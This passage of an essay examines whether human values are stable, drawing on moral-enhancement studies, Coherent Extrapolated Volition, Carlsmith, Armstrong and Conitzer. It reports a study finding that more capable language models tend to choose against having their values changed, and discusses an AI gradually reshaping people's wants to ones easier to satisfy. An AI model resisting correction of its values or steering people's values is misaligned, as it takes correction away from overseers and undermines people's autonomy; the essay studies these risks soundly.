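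*What's In It for Me?* tested several explanations for why people leave their moral traits alone, in a series of British studies. People saw fewer moral faults in themselves than other faults, and expected to gain less happiness by correcting them. If that also explains the 2008 results, most participants turned down the kindness pill because they thought they were kind enough already. The studies found no support for two other explanations, that moral traits are harder to change or that they are more central to a person's character.

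Other studies have found that many people want to change. Most participants in *Moral Migration* wanted to become more empathic, and over 15 weeks their empathy tended to grow faster than that of the other participants. *How and Why People Want to Be More Moral* asked 1,818 people to describe one change that would make them more moral. They most often mentioned compassion, though the question presupposed that they wanted to improve. Reynolds (2020) cites a study in which 78% of people wanted to increase at least one of five broad personality traits.

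Perhaps, then, people object mainly to the pill. *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* describes an experiment in which 293 Americans read about a 13-year-old bully who is offered a programme to increase his empathy. Some read that the programme was a drug, and others that it was a video game. The participants disapproved of biomedical means of moral improvement but were open to other methods.

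The other methods are weak, at least so far. *Change goals robustly predict trait growth* (2020) compared people who strongly wanted to change with people who had an average desire to change. Over 16 weeks, the first group gained about 0.16 standard deviations more than the second in extraversion and emotional stability, but only about 0.05 more in agreeableness, the trait closest to kindness. Even if that rate continued, which is doubtful, the first group would need about six years to gain one standard deviation more in agreeableness than the second. People's ability to change themselves is therefore tightly limited, and some of the stability of character comes from failed attempts to change it.

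None of these studies offered anyone a pill to care *less* about something, which is what Turner was asking about. Researchers could ask some people how much money they would want to take an imaginary pill that makes them slightly kinder, and ask others the same about a pill that makes them slightly less kind. If Omohundro's argument is right, people should demand far more for becoming less kind. If they only want to stay as they are, the two prices should be about the same. Repeating the offer after each imaginary dose would also test Alexander's slope.

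### Machines with preferences

Omohundro was writing about machines, and he expected capable ones to have clear preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. The more capable models' answers were more consistent with one another, as if based on a single scale of value, and these models also tended to choose against having their values changed. Critics suspect that the method creates some of this consistency. Ariba Khan and colleagues found in 2025 that models' answers to questions about values can shift considerably with the format of the question. The result is also weak evidence about people. The study compared separate models rather than following one as it grew, so it did not show a set of values surviving an increase in power. The models had also learned from human writing, in which people often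 defend their values. And preferences that are consistent with one another can still change over time.

### What people would want if they knew more

Whether people would keep their values becomes a practical question if someone builds a very powerful AI to serve those values. The AI would have to identify which values to serve, and people's current wishes are often mistaken, so they are a poor guide.

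In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He gave the example of a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In one sense the man wants box A, but a helpful friend would give him box B. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should treat humanity as this friend would.

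The AI would extrapolate each person's wishes in this way and act where they agreed. Yudkowsky recognised that they might not agree. He used "spread" for cases where the AI can't predict what someone would come to want, "muddle" for cases where a person's wishes contradict one another, and "distance" for how hard it would be for someone to recognise the result as their own. He wanted the AI to be cautious where these were large. He also meant the procedure to be a starting point, which people's extrapolated wishes could replace with something better.

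The diamond example is an easy case because the man's aim stays the same and only his information improves. If human values are stable in themselves, most of the extrapolation would work the same way. If human limits only make them look stable, knowing more and thinking faster would loosen one of the limits that Armstrong thought held values in place, and the AI might be working out what someone with different values wants. Yudkowsky's clause about the people we wish we were offers some protection, because it lets present wishes guide the change. But a long series of small improvements could still leave a person with values she would have rejected at the start, even if she approved of each improvement after it was made.

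The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a different objection in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). People can be idealised in many ways, and the results may differ. A woman might be unsure whether it is wrong to eat pigs. One procedure would teach her everything about pigs' minds, another would have her live on a farm for ten years, and a third would have her argue with philosophers for a thousand years. Each might leave her with a different firm opinion. She can't find out which procedure is right by asking her ideal self, because she has three, and each may endorse the procedure that produced it.

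Some procedures are plainly worse than others, such as one that involves lying to her. But if several good ones remain, her present values may not determine which to use. She would then have to choose what kind of person to become, rather than just discover what she had wanted all along. This objection applies whether or not human limits only make values look stable, because the ideal versions of her could disagree with each other even if each held its values with perfect stability.

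### Extending values one step at a time

Armstrong's value extrapolation is less ambitious, because it only extends the values people already have to new situations.

In the conversation with Filan, Armstrong described a simple exercise his company had used to test the idea. An AI is trained on pictures of two handwritten digits, one above the other. A zero above a zero is labeled "zero", and a one above a one is labeled "one". The AI is then shown a zero above a one. It could follow the top digit or the bottom one, since both rules fit its training. Armstrong wants it to notice the problem and produce both candidates rather than silently settle on one.

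People see two features in these pictures, but a computer could also use the left curve of the upper zero, or hundreds of other details. Which details matter depends on which ones stop appearing together in the new pictures. If the new pictures show digits whose left and right halves don't match, the AI needs a different set of candidate features. Similarly, nobody in 1700 could have listed all the ways the parts of marriage might one day be separated from each other, so nobody could have said which parts they valued independently of the rest.

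A system must still choose between the candidates, and Armstrong listed several ways to do it. It could rely on people's judgments or an idealised version of them. It could start with people's specific values and fit them to their more general preferences about what their values should be, or start with the general preferences and adjust the specific values. He didn't know which method would work best, and expected some to fail immediately. The problem Carlsmith identified applies to these methods too, since each might extend the same values differently.

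Armstrong saw two puzzles in his story of the half-sentient teddy bears. The first is whether the shareholders' gains make up for the lost share price, which one could at least try to calculate. The second, whether it is right to make such bears, is harder because hardly anyone already has an opinion about it. The human brain tissue made him uncomfortable, but then he thought of people's good relationships with pets, which are less sentient than we are. Before deciding, he wanted to know whether the bears could suffer. Someone who thought first of slavery might reason just as sensibly and reach the opposite verdict.

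### An AI that moves its own target

Both proposals treat human values as something for the AI to discover. Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, worries that a powerful AI would also change them. A system whose only goal is to give people whatever they want would affect what they want through its conversation, teaching and inventions, and later perhaps through drugs and genetic engineering. Dearnaley compares this to a self-driving car that steers by a weather vane attached to its own front.

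The AI's goal is to give people what they want, and that goal stays the same when their wants change, just as someone who aims to wear the latest fashion can buy new clothes every year without changing her aim. Gandhi's reason for refusing the pill therefore gives the AI no reason to protect people's current values. It would even have a reason to encourage wishes that are easy to satisfy.

Even a small influence could change people's values a lot over time. If it moved them 1% of the remaining way towards something more convenient each year, they would have gone half the distance in about 69 years. Each generation might approve of the next small step, even though the first generation would have been horrified by the result. This is the same slope as in Alexander's Gandhi example, except that a whole society changes and nobody in particular is offering the changes.

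Dearnaley considers several remedies and finds problems with all of them. The AI could be required to leave people's values alone, but anything so closely involved in their lives cannot avoid influencing them. It might be possible to forbid it from using terror, lies and addiction, which visibly damage people, but there is no neutral way to bring up a child. The AI could serve the values people held just before it arrived, which would at least be well documented, but those people would have had no considered views about technologies nobody had yet imagined. Following an average of people's values over several decades would only slow the drift.

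The AI's influence is less serious if people's values return to where they were after a disturbance, because the effect would fade once the AI stopped exerting it. But if ordinary limits keep values in place, an AI that removes those limits could change people's values permanently, even without intending to.

### What the ants would have wanted

In Conitzer's analogy between ants and people, humans who serve ants write imaginary memoirs, each describing an arrangement that goes wrong. In one, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters, release them beside the ants' colonies and then kill them. In another, the humans may only do things that ants could recognise, so they can lead an infected ant away from its colony but may not develop a drug against the fungus that is destroying the colonies.

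A third group treats the Ant Hill as sacred. Nobody may alter it or take the ants anywhere else, and humans fill other planets with laboratories used only to keep the ants safe on Earth. These ants keep what they value but can never have anything better, including things they might have wanted.

The council that tries to work out what ants would want if they understood more is the closest of these to Yudkowsky's proposal. Conitzer doubts that there is always an answer, because an ant that could understand near-light-speed travel would hardly be an ant. The council might give up on the question and try to maximize the ants' pleasure and minimize their pain, but that would be the humans' idea of what is good for ants, not the ants' own.

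People can learn physics, question an AI at length and change their minds, and an AI might turn out to be only somewhat cleverer than the cleverest people. Conitzer thinks it would be rash to count on this, since people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum theory a century after physicists developed it. He also thinks much depends on whether there are moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone wants. If there are, a superintelligent AI might find them more reliably than people could, and the stability of human values would matter less. Otherwise, people's own values may be the AI's only guide, and they may not cover all the choices it faces.

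### What each reading recommends

The two readings give different advice about what a powerful AI should follow.

| The AI follows | If something in people holds their values in place | If human limits hold them in place |
|---|---|---|
| What people would want if they knew more and thought better | A good guide, since it mostly removes mistakes | Risky, since the improved people may want quite different things |
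| What people want at the time | Safe in the long run, though it repeats their mistakes | Dangerous, since the AI can move its own target |
| A fixed list of present values | Unnecessary, and it prevents corrections | The only one of the three that surely keeps them, but it keeps their errors too |

The last row is the hardest to accept on either reading. If British planters had drawn up a list in 1750, it would have protected slavery. People who believe the limits reading therefore have to decide how much they mind losing their values, as well as how likely they are to lose them. Some may prefer to let their descendants care about different things, as people who don't mind growing old already do.

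A cautious policy could suit both readings. People could change their values for a limited period, after which the change would automatically reverse and they would decide whether to make it permanent. That would ease Paul's difficulty, because they would know from experience what they were choosing. It would also slow Alexander's slide if they compared each later change with their original selves rather than their latest ones. Some changes, such as having a child, can't be tried temporarily, and people who remember holding different values may not return to quite the ones they started with. The policy would still provide evidence that nobody has now about what people choose after holding both sets of values.
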